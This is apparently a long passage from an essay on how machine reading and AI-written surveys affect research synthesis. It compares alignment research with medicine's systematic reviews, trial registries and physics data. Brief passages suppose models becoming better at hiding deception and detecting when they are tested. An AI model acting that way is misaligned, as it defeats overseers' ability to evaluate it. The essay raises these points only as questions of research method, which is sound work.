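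*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines what seems to be a different collapse model, in which AI agents replace human effort. It objects that the main result depends on how much effort people would stop making, which the model's designers didn't measure. Peterson's figures have a similar limitation. They show how a collapse could happen, but nobody has fitted the model behind them to data from a real field.

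### What researchers have measured

The largest study of narrowing covers AI use in general. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from several eras of AI. They found that scientists who used AI tools did consistently better professionally, but that science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics. AI-assisted work also led to less follow-on engagement. James Evans, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the study on slowed progress in large fields.

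This supports Messeri and Crockett's concern about monocultures but provides little evidence about summaries. Hao and colleagues think AI-assisted work moves towards the areas with the most data. A biologist who predicts protein structures with AI could contribute to that trend even if she reads every relevant paper herself. Hao and colleagues want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, and this remedy also has little to do with reading. In alignment, the equivalent of a data-rich area might be a behaviour that already has a popular benchmark.

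Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied language models, though mainly as writing aids. Their data included 2.1 million preprints from three repositories, 28,000 peer reviews and 246 million online visits to scientific documents. They compared authors who began using language models with similar authors who didn't, before and after the change. Adopters' output rose by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. The models may not have caused all of this increase, because people have more reason to try a writing tool when they have several projects to write up.

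Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing, once a sign of a good paper, went with lower quality among papers written with language models. Many of the more elaborate ones had little substance. This makes it harder for newcomers to choose what to read, because they can no longer rely on polished prose as a rough sign that the author took care.

Their citation results are evidence against narrowing, since adopters cited more varied work, including books and newer, less-cited papers. However, co-author Mathijs de Vaan says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the team counted only citations it could confirm as real. More varied reference lists also don't prove that adopters read or understood what they cited.

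There is less evidence about which sources models choose by themselves. Peterson asked two small models to list 20 languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and sign languages once, although Italian has about 68 million speakers and sign languages have about 72 million users in total. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets many sign languages against a single spoken one. But the result fits other research that Peterson cites, in which models better recalled facts that were common in their training data.

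*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring citation preferences. Lin and colleagues compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that pairs shared 60–70% of their references on average. They suspect that the surveys' authors relied on similar machine output. But experts who independently review a narrow topic should also cite many of the same papers, and the paper gives no figure for surveys written before ChatGPT. It also cites a finding from research on the SurveyForge system that machine-written surveys miss influential papers and overcite obscure ones. That is nearly the opposite of favouring famous names, so it's too early to say which kind of work models tend to cite.

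### The flood of machine-written surveys

Lin and colleagues think machine-written surveys are overwhelming researchers, much as a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack shuts down a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The number of these papers rose every year, and faster from about 2022. Their average score from a detector of AI-written text followed the same pattern, and so did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with almost no collaborators.

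The timing fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but language model research also grew quickly after that, which gave people more to survey. The clearest signs of waste are surveys that duplicate each other. More than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, appeared within about a month. Several suspect surveys of one type of image model divided the subject in nearly the same way.

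Lin and colleagues also fear that such surveys will begin to cite each other, making weak papers look important. They don't measure this, but a related problem can arise when models search the web. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), a model's answers become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. The paper adds that AI detectors wouldn't help if people took their ideas from a model but wrote the text themselves.

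Lin and colleagues propose replacing many of these one-off surveys with "Dynamic Live Surveys". A community would maintain one survey of a subject, software would suggest updates, and experts would decide what to include. Readers could see every earlier version. This seems a better use of machine reading than producing more static overviews, but like the volunteer digests, it would depend on editors staying.

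### arXiv's rule on reviews

On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its practice for reviews and position papers in computer science, which moderators had previously accepted at their discretion. These papers must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv, as Boboris (2025) announced in *Attention Authors*. The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without proof of acceptance. According to the announcement, as quoted by HKUST Library, language models had made papers without new results especially "fast and easy to write".

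Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak tested this reasoning in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, the study that found more AI-written text in reviews than in other papers. They estimated that authors posted about 4,800 machine-written reviews in computer science in 2025, and about 26,800 machine-written papers of other kinds. Even if the rule kept out every machine-written review, it would remove only about 15% of all machine-written papers.

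These estimates rely on abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the full text of 430 flagged papers, it flagged only 58% of them, so both totals are probably too high. It flagged a smaller share of reviews than of other papers, which slightly strengthens their objection.

The rule could still make sense if a bad review does more harm than a bad experiment. Someone who relies on a poor review may be wrong about a whole subject, rather than about the one result in a poor experimental paper. Elazar and Antoniak's counts can't show whether bad reviews do more harm.

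The rule affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category but only 2.4% in Computer Vision. Elazar and Antoniak warn that Computers and Society could lose about half its papers. That is an upper limit, because their sample includes reviews that had already passed peer review, which the rule allows. When they grouped papers by subject, "safety research" had the highest share of reviews and position papers, at 59.7%, though that label comes from the research database OpenAlex and doesn't necessarily mean AI safety.

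For alignment, the main drawback is probably delay. Ji and colleagues posted their survey on arXiv in 2023, but today they would have to wait until a journal or conference accepted it. The same is true of position papers, including many research agendas. Their writers can post them on the Alignment Forum instead, and some can use a university repository, such as the one Stanford Libraries offers to Stanford's own authors. The work stays available, but a newcomer has more places to search.

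The rule didn't stop arXiv's growth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 requests for support. On 1 October, arXiv introduced a limit for every author as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Each person may submit two papers a month, including any that are rejected (Avasthi, 2026). *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October.

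One month is too short to judge the limit, and most researchers probably never submit more than two papers a month. No one seems to have published a comparison of surveys from before and after the 2025 rule, so it isn't clear whether bad surveys have become rarer or good ones harder to find.

Avasthi, a scientist, objects to both policies. She argues that arXiv should adapt to a faster pace of research instead of limiting how much science enters the record to what its volunteers have time to check. But posting more papers doesn't give anyone more time to read them. Readers would need better ways to sort the extra papers that are sound, and without the volunteers' checks they would lose time to the ones that aren't.

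### Whether people read any better

Defenders of machine reading can reply that people already follow fashions and famous authors. The crowding that Chu and Evans found in large fields predates language models. Human-written reviews also steer readers towards some papers. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that writers who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar narrowing, although AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

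Similar fears are old. Peterson mentions Yeh Meng-te, a twelfth-century scholar who argued that the rise of books had made people worse at memorising and comparing texts and led them to repeat errors. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, recalls finding useful books by chance next to the one he had come to the library for. Libraries worried that readers would lose these chance finds when they moved online, and some offered a virtual shelf to browse, which Gans never used.

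These comparisons show that critics shouldn't measure machine reading against an ideal reader who goes through everything with an open mind. The new losses could still be large, though. Different groups of people follow different fashions, and that variety could shrink if most people get their information from a few models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that the companies behind those models would then gain a great deal of influence over which ideas spread.

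Developers can also build tools that look for neglected work. A tool could ignore citation counts when it ranks papers, report the best evidence against its own summary, or compare answers from several models. The newcomer's database of AI safety papers already helps readers find some little-known work. Peterson's results are also encouraging, since a tool that missed only the rarest ideas did little damage.

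Such tools won't help much if nobody asks for them. On some problems, Anthropic's automated researchers kept almost entirely to one approach even though they had a survey of many. Messeri and Crockett would add that someone who already feels well informed has little reason to ask for a second opinion. A tool would therefore probably do more good by showing neglected papers by default than by offering them as an option.

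### Solutions without understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians have recently had to deal with answers that arrive faster than people can absorb them. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A week later, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a protest, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. Tao (2026), who also signed the declaration, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

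The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to AI companies treating solutions as the goal, when for mathematicians a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI solutions often appear before anyone has written them up properly, identified the new methods or credited earlier work. They also fear that if no mathematicians are willing to develop AI's ideas, nobody will pass them on to the next generation.

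Their complaint is about proofs, not literature summaries, but it shows that a field can gain a correct and important result while its members understand little more than before. Later researchers can then use the result, but newcomers can't learn why it holds.

Not all mathematicians agree that understanding comes first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) thinks they range from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to tell either group that it is wrong. But he agrees that people learn a lot from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but when such differences later came up in class, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.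 A student who goes straight to a summary might lose this benefit.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) gives two further replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He sees machine-generated proofs as another such tool, provided a computer has verified them. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but thinks they should also have criticised their own institutions. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing papers when universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for doing the same.

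Doğan's criticism also applies to alignment, where researchers get little credit for explaining or checking other people's work. Nguyen's defence is harder to apply. A mathematician can safely build on a proof that nobody understands if a computer has checked every step, but alignment researchers seldom have a comparable check. An explanation can pass most of its tests and still be incomplete, as happened with the coset account of the permutation network.

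## Whether systematic reviews made other fields cumulative

Doctors have to test a treatment by giving it to some patients and not to others, and any single trial may mislead them through bad luck or bad design. Medical researchers therefore had a strong reason to combine their results, and since the 1990s they have built an elaborate system for doing so. The system seems to have made evidence much easier to find and judge, but it has done less to make researchers use earlier work when they plan new studies.

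### The streptokinase trials

The best-known evidence that leaving results uncombined harms a field concerns streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Researchers ran 33 trials of it in heart attack patients between 1959 and 1988. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) calculated how early combining the results would have shown that the drug saved lives.

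In a *cumulative meta-analysis*, the analyst adds trials in order of date and recalculates the pooled estimate and its 95% confidence interval after each one. The interval usually narrows as the number of patients grows. By the usual standard, the treatment is considered effective once the whole interval shows a benefit.

For streptokinase, that happened in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The pooled odds ratio was 0.74, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.92. An odds ratio here is the odds of dying with the drug divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the drug. If 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients die, an odds ratio of 0.74 means that about 76 of every 1,000 treated patients die.

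Another 25 trials then enrolled 34,542 patients, or 93% of the eventual total. They narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Two of them, GISSI in 1986 and ISIS-2 in 1988, enrolled 28,899 of these patients. If the benefit was already clear, thousands of people in the comparison groups, and many patients outside the trials, went without a drug that might have saved them. According to *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995), the fall in deaths was highly significant by 1977, but doctors didn't widely recommend such treatment until ten years later.

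The example has become a textbook case, but Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, dispute it on two grounds.

Their statistical objection is that testing the pooled result after every trial raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual threshold still has a 5% chance of finding an effect, and five evenly spaced tests on growing data have about a 14% chance. *Trial sequential analysis* corrects for this by requiring a more extreme result while the number of patients is small. The threshold relaxes as the total approaches the number needed for a firm conclusion, which Boesen and Gluud put at 8,597. By this standard, the evidence became conclusive around 1985, with the ISAM trial. GISSI and ISIS-2 had both started before ISAM's results came out.

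Boesen and Gluud also object that the early trials were too different to pool. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, and others with glucose, the blood thinner heparin or no treatment. The larger trials counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months, and some had unclear randomisation or let doctors know who was getting the drug. When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials that compared streptokinase with a placebo or no treatment, the result was barely significant at the end of GISSI. They conclude that both large trials were justified.

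Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed trial sequential analysis, and they didn't register a plan for their analysis. But their point about comparability seems right and doesn't depend on the statistics. The evidence for the drug in 1973 was probably strong enough to guide the next trial but too weak to make further trials pointless.

The history also suggests that a lack of synthesis wasn't the whole problem. The ISIS-2 investigators had pooled the earlier trials themselves in 1982 and 1985, and the second time they wrote that no plausible bias could explain the benefit. They still thought they needed a large trial to confirm it, at a time when the medical community was reluctant to accept meta-analyses. Doctors had some reason for caution. Magnesium, another heart attack treatment and the main subject of Egger and Davey Smith's article, had looked effective in a meta-analysis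 but turned out not to be.

Stricter standards protect against such mistakes but leave less evidence to work with. Boesen and Gluud describe an analysis of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery:

| Trials included | Was the benefit established? |
|---|---|
| All 128 trials | Yes |
| The 38 with a low risk of bias | Past the threshold for benefit, but with fewer patients than a firm conclusion needs |
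| The two registered in advance with a fixed main outcome | Far from it |

A sufficiently strict reviewer can always justify one more trial, as Boesen and Gluud admit.

### Whether researchers use earlier trials

Streptokinase is a single case. To see how often researchers take earlier trials into account, Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, checked whether the reports of 1,523 trials published from 1963 to 2004 cited trials on the same question that had come out more than a year earlier. They found the trials in 227 meta-analyses, so they knew which ones addressed the same question.

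The median report cited 21% of the earlier trials it could have cited. Researchers didn't seem to be picking out the large trials, because the cited ones included only 24% of the patients in earlier trials. Among the 1,101 reports that could have cited at least five earlier trials, 23% cited none and another 23% cited one. The median number of trials cited was two, no matter how many there were to cite.

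Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell why researchers didn't cite earlier trials, and some may have considered those trials during planning. A team that cites one good review also has less need to cite 20 individual trials. The low figures are therefore stronger evidence of poor reporting than of wasted trials.

In *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for citations of reviews instead. They chose 4,003 trials for which a relevant systematic review from Cochrane, the main organisation for medical reviews, had been available for at least two years. The share citing any systematic review doubled from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% in 2020–2021, but over a quarter of the recent trials still cited none.

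The cause of the rise is hard to identify. Reporting guidelines began to recommend citing a review, and in 2017 a group of research funders called for funding only studies that take existing reviews into account. Journal requirements made no measurable difference, perhaps because editors didn't enforce them, though only 142 of the trials appeared in journals with an explicit rule. Citation habits also vary a lot between specialties. About 70% of psychiatry trials cited a systematic review, compared with 26% in ophthalmology.

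Researchers can cite a review without having used it. *Assessment of research waste part 2* examined 18 large trials of vitamin D and reported that ten had a relevant review available before recruitment, but only three of those ten cited it. Nine of the 18 trials cited reviews published after the decision to run the trial. Those reviews may have helped the researchers interpret their results, but they came too late to help decide whether the trial was worth running.

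### What Cochrane changed

In 1979 the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane challenged every medical specialty to critically summarise all its randomised trials and periodically update the summary. He considered obstetrics the worst specialty in this respect. A group in Oxford responded by compiling a register of trials in pregnancy and childbirth, which more than 100 contributors used to write systematic reviews. The group sold the reviews on floppy disks that it updated twice a year. Readers could see on screen how the pooled estimate changed as the software added each trial.

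The Oxford reviews became the model for the rest of medicine. In October 1993, about 80 people met in Oxford and agreed to set up an international collaboration, according to Cochrane's own history. Starr, Chalmers and colleagues (2009), in *The origins, evolution, and future of The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, describe how it worked. Some of them helped to build it, so they are well informed but not neutral. It introduced or spread several practices:

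- **Published protocols.** Reviewers make their rules public in advance, so one who discovers that a drug reduces pain but doesn't improve mobility can't quietly make pain the main outcome.
- **Registered titles.** Reviewers register the title of a planned review, so that two teams don't answer the same question.
- **Shared searching.** Volunteers pooled the trials they found, partly by going through journals by hand. By about 2009 the register had some 550,000 reports of trials, far more than any single review team could have collected.
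- **Bias ratings.** Since 2008, reviewers have used a standard table to record how each study might be biased and why they think so.
- **Updates and corrections.** Reviewers revise their work when new trials appear or when readers point out mistakes.

Protocols remained rare outside such organisations. *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015* (2015) reports that 89% of published reviews didn't mention working from one.

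*Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews (MECIR)* (Higgins, Lasserson and colleagues, 2023) sets out Cochrane's current rules, with 75 standards for conducting a review and 11 for updating one. Reviewers should look beyond journals to dissertations, reports and conference abstracts, and should repeat their searches before they publish. The rules also cover retractions, because a study may be found fraudulent after publication. Few of the standards prescribe a specific method. Reviewers may use any kind of meta-analysis, for example, but they have to use Cochrane's tool to rate bias in randomised trials.

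The bias ratings are probably the most useful part of a systematic review for stopping wrong results from circulating. A plain summary of the streptokinase trials would list an unblinded comparison with heparin next to a blinded comparison with a placebo. A bias table shows readers which one to trust, and another reviewer can dispute the rating without repeating the whole review.

Even careful reviews were hard for outsiders to use. Starr and colleagues mention that a decision-maker could need over 12 hours to extract the key information from a single Cochrane review. In 2008, Cochrane introduced a one-page table listing the size of each main effect, the number of patients and the quality of the evidence. In tests, these tables improved readers' understanding by about two-thirds. An excellent synthesis can therefore still be of little use to newcomers to a field if nobody has made it readable.

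### Out-of-date and redundant reviews

A systematic review starts to go out of date as soon as the reviewers stop searching for studies. They have less reason to update it than they had to write it, because an update takes much of the same work and earns less credit. Cochrane tried to encourage updates by giving each review's lead author a free subscription that expired after two years unless they updated the review, but in 2009 Starr and colleagues listed updating among the continuing challenges.

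Systematic reviews become incomplete sooner in a fast-growing field. If a literature doubles every year, a review that was complete when its search ended covers half of the literature a year later and a quarter after two years.

There can also be too many reviews. In 2016 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that researchers were mass-producing systematic reviews and meta-analyses, many of them redundant, misleading or shaped by conflicts of interest. Cochrane's list of titles prevented most duplication among its own teams, but researchers elsewhere could still review the same questions. Every trial in Jia and colleagues' sample had a Cochrane review available, but only 31% cited one, while 42% cited a review from elsewhere.

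Two reviews of the same question can be useful if the second team checks the first team's work. If neither review mentions the other, a reader who finds conflicting conclusions has to work out which trials each team left out, work that a review is supposed to save. So requiring reviews to be systematic doesn't by itself prevent the flood of surveys that Lin and colleagues complain about in computer science.

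Medicine's main way of keeping reviews up to date is the *living systematic review*. Reviewers repeat their search at short intervals, perhaps every month, and add any new studies they find. They state in the protocol, in advance, how often they will search and what would make them revise their conclusions.

A living review is in effect a cumulative meta-analysis updated as trials arrive, so it has the same problem of repeated testing. A team that announces an effect the first time the confidence interval excludes zero will sometimes be reporting a chance result. A living review also depends on people continuing to maintain it, as do the live surveys that Lin and colleagues propose.

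### Agreed values in physics

Physicists do consult a synthesis before they start work. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration, maintains the *Review of Particle Physics*, which lists agreed values for the masses, lifetimes and other properties of particles. A physicist who needs one of these values usually looks it up there instead of reading the original papers.

The group gives more weight to precise measurements, as a meta-analyst would, and it has a simple rule for disagreement. Suppose two equally precise experiments measure a quantity as 10 ± 1 and 14 ± 1. Their average is 12, and the standard formula gives it an uncertainty of 1/√2, or about 0.7. But both results are two standard errors away from the average, which is more than chance would normally produce. The group measures the excess with a scale factor:

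- Square each distance and add them up: 2² + 2² = 8.
- Divide by the number of measurements minus one: 8 / 1 = 8.
- Take the square root: √8 = 2.8.

It then multiplies the uncertainty by this factor, which gives 12 ± 2. Later users can tell from the wider range that somebody has probably underestimated an error, even if nobody knows who. The listings also show measurements that the group left out of its average.

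This works because every laboratory measures the same thing. An electron has the same mass in Geneva and Chicago, and will have the same mass in 20 years. Patients vary, so medical reviewers spend a lot of effort deciding which trials are similar enough to combine.

### How reviews redirect attention

Most fields rely on reviews less formal than those of Cochrane or the Particle Data Group. Annual Reviews, for example, publishes journals of review articles that are written by invited experts and don't go through ordinary peer review.

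*Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) studied how review articles affect the papers they cover. It considered three possibilities. A review could draw attention to every paper it mentions. It could replace those papers, so that people cite the review and stop reading the originals. Or it could leave out most of the literature but highlight a few papers and show how they connect.

Their data covered 5.9 million articles published from 1990 to 2016 in 1,155 journals. For a sample of these, they modelled how citations normally rise and fall with a paper's age and looked for a change in that pattern after an Annual Reviews article cited the paper. They excluded citations from the reviews themselves. They also adjusted for how often other researchers cited a paper alongside reviewed ones, since papers that attract reviewers may differ from the rest.

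Based on the model's average coefficient, a paper received about 11% fewer citations a year after its first review than the model would otherwise predict, and about 30% fewer after its third. Among papers that a review covered, the median predicted loss was nearly 40%. About 30% of them gained, but only around one in eight of those more than doubled their citations.

The papers that benefited from a review tended to be those that connected separate groups. McMahan and McFarland mapped which papers researchers cited together in the seven years before and after each review. Before the review, the literature usually consisted of small clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards, more of it was organized around a few central papers, with the others connected mainly through them.

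Some of this would have happened anyway, because experts tend to review subjects that are already coming together. When McMahan and McFarland compared about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere, the additional loss of clustering shrank from 21% of a standard deviation to 7%. Reviews therefore seem to have a real but modest effect on the structure of a field. McMahan and McFarland found no sign that reviewers gave their own papers an extra boost, although reviewers cited themselves more than other authors did.

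People may still be using a result after citations to the original paper fall, because newcomers can learn it from a review and cite that instead. This is an efficient way for a field to build on a result. But once nobody reads the original paper, a mistake in it can go unnoticed for a long time, and so can a reviewer's misreading of the paper.

The study is somewhat encouraging for a divided literature like alignment's. A good review can connect separate groups by pointing to the work that links them. But it also makes the crowding that Chu and Evans found more likely, because the whole subject then centers on fewer papers, and much depends on who chooses them.

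### What transfers to alignment

Pooling results is the part of the medical system that transfers worst to alignment research. The streptokinase trials all counted deaths, and they were arguably still too different to combine. Alignment researchers often don't even measure the same outcome. They define deception or sycophancy in their own ways, test for it with their own prompts, and study models that companies replace within months.

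Suppose three teams test whether a training method makes models less deceptive:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, released in 2024 | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| B, released in 2025 | 8% | 6% | −2 points |
| C, released in 2026 | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

The average change is a drop of 3.7 points, but that figure doesn't represent any of the three results and hides the most important pattern, which is that the benefit disappeared. This may be because newer models have less deception to remove or are better at hiding it, or because the third team used a harder test.

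Pooling could still work for narrower questions. If ten teams ran the same test on the same open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they would be measuring a fixed object, much as particle physicists do. They could then use the Particle Data Group's scale factor to check whether their results differed by more than chance would explain. But the pooled result would describe only that model, which people may have stopped using before all ten teams finished.

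The rest of Cochrane's system doesn't require a common outcome. Alignment reviewers could publish protocols, register titles to avoid duplication, share their searches, and update their conclusions. They could also rate bias, though they would need different questions from medicine's. They could ask whether the researchers chose their prompts after seeing results, whether the model could detect that it was being tested, and whether the researchers tried the method on more than one model family. A table of these ratings would help a newcomer even if nobody calculated an average.

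### The systematic reviews of alignment so far

Alignment researchers have borrowed the method for at least three reviews. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) covered research on human–computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, and included 411 of 34,213 papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examined what risks safety research addresses and what remedies it proposes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to establish what researchers mean by value alignment.

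| Review | Literature up to | Papers considered | Papers kept | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | January 2024 | 34,213 | 411 | Definitions and a framework |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | November 2023 | 2,783 | 383 | Categories of risks and methods |
| McKinlay and colleagues | November 2023 | 809 | 172 | Six themes and a definition |

All three produced a way of organising the literature, which is what they set out to do and may well be what a newcomer needs first. None of them pooled results to estimate how well an alignment method works, so a reader can't learn from them whether a particular training method reduces deception.

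Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search rules also shaped what they found. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The most common risk in their sample was noisy or unusual data, a standard concern in machine learning. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether people can correct an AI system that resists. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk, and that is true of the mostly peer-reviewed literature they searched. But they acknowledge leaving out the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where much of the work on undesirable behaviour appears.

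McKinlay and colleagues searched one database, Scopus, for final publications in computer science. They got 734 results and followed up 75 more papers from reference lists. One person coded the texts, and coded only 85 of the 172 papers in full. Cochrane's rules call for a wider search that includes unpublished reports, which would make far more difference in alignment than it usually does in medicine.

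The two reviews about definitions overlap considerably. Shen and colleagues complain that researchers use terms such as "values" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they propose treating alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. McKinlay and colleagues complain that definitions are often shallow or missing, and also define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. The agreement may mean that both teams noticed something important. But Cochrane registered titles to prevent this kind of overlap, where two large projects ask such similar questions and end their searches within about two months of each other. The second team could perhaps have reviewed a question that nobody else had.

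All three are badly out of date. McKinlay and colleagues' review appeared in September 2025, 22 months after the end of the period it covers. About nine-tenths of the safety papers in the 2026 conference classification date from 2024 or later, too late for these reviews to cover. Shen and colleagues set up an online reading list for newer work, which helps people find papers but doesn't revise the review's findings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a one-off review captures the field only at the moment of the search.

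### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing alignment has to a maintained, official synthesis. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a large group of experts writes it with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It covers what advanced AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how to manage them, so alignment is only part of its subject.

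The report resembles an Annual Reviews article more than a Cochrane review, because its writers choose the evidence by expert judgement. But they come from many countries and don't all share the alignment community's assumptions, and the report describes where experts disagree. For a field with no common measures, an honest account of a disagreement may be more useful than an average.

The report also shows how quickly even a large, well-supported synthesis can age. Bengio's team finished the first edition in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were much better than those of earlier systems, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. The team has since published shorter updates between the yearly editions. This brings the report closer to a living review, at least for AI capabilities, where a new benchmark score is easy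 to add. An update on whether an alignment method works takes longer, because someone first has to decide whether the latest experiment tested the same thing as earlier ones.

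## Whether registries and shared databases helped other fields

A systematic review can combine only the results that reviewers can find. If researchers publish their successes but not their failures, a review that follows all of Cochrane's rules can still reach the wrong answer. Researchers call this problem *publication bias*, and medicine's registries exist partly to expose it.

### Twenty trials of a useless drug

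Suppose 20 teams each test a drug that has no effect on blood pressure. By the usual standard, each trial has a 5% chance of finding a significant effect by luck, so on average one of the 20 will find one. Say each trial's estimate has a standard error of 2 points, and one team finds a drop of 4.2 points, just large enough to count as significant. Nine other teams find smaller drops, and the remaining ten find rises that exactly cancel out all ten drops.

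| Trials that the teams publish | Pooled drop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| The ten that found a drop | 1.6 | 0.3 to 2.8 |
| The one with a significant result | 4.2 | 0.3 to 8.1 |

The middle row is the most worrying because pooling its ten trials makes a useless drug look effective, even though nine of them were inconclusive. More trials selected in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

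Real literatures can be nearly as selective. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, researchers published 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative ones. If half of 100 trials were positive, readers would see 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and would think the drugs worked in about two-thirds of trials.

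A similar bias can arise within a single trial. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will be significant. They can then present that one as the purpose of the trial. A registry reveals missing trials and also lets readers check which outcome the researchers said they would measure.

### Heart trials before and after registration

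In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for signs that registration had changed what trials found. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
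| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The success rate fell from 57% to 8%. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers used to measure many things and report the most favourable, which registration made harder. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. If they had been able to make that measure their main outcome, about half of the later trials would have counted as successes, not far below the earlier rate. The study is much weaker evidence about unpublished trials, because Kaplan and Irvin chose large ones, which researchers nearly always publish.

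Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall in positive results. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have made positive results more likely. A shortage of promising new drugs seems an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier studies had examined. Kaplan and Irvin find it harder to dismiss improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. NHLBI staff also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, and may have favoured questions whose answers were more uncertain.

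Another possible cause, based on the list of trials, is a change in what the trials measured. Before 2000, the main outcome in 16 of 30 trials was something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can change without preventing any heart attacks. Only four of the 25 later trials used such a measure, while the rest counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths. But even among trials that counted events, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in what trials measured can't be the whole explanation.

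The dates also weaken the case for registration. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Researchers registered those 18 trials after starting them but before publishing the results. Kaplan and Irvin decline to say that registration caused the fall, which seems right.

### Papers accepted before the results

Psychologists have gone further than registration with *registered reports*, for which researchers send a journal their hypothesis and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, so neither the authors nor the editors have much reason to prefer a positive one.

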